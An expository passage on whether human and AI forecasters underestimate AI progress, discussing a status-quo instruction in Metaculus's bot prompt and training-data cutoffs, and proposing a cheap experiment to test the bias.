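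The limited evidence suggests that AI forecasters share the human bias. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, and OpenAI announced a solution in September. Some experts he consulted doubt that the forecasters' methods are flawed. One surprising outcome can't settle that, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen.

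The prompts people give AI forecasters could add to any bias. Metaculus tells its own bots, in their standard prompt, that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no, but it could easily make a forecast too low when the question is whether AI will pass a certain score by December. A model's training data also end some months before it makes a forecast, so it may underestimate what current systems can do unless it searches for recent results.

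Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same model the same questions about AI with and without the sentence about the status quo, and with and without a table of recent scores, then comparing the errors once the outcomes are known. The questions would have to be about the future, because the model's training data may include the answers to older ones.
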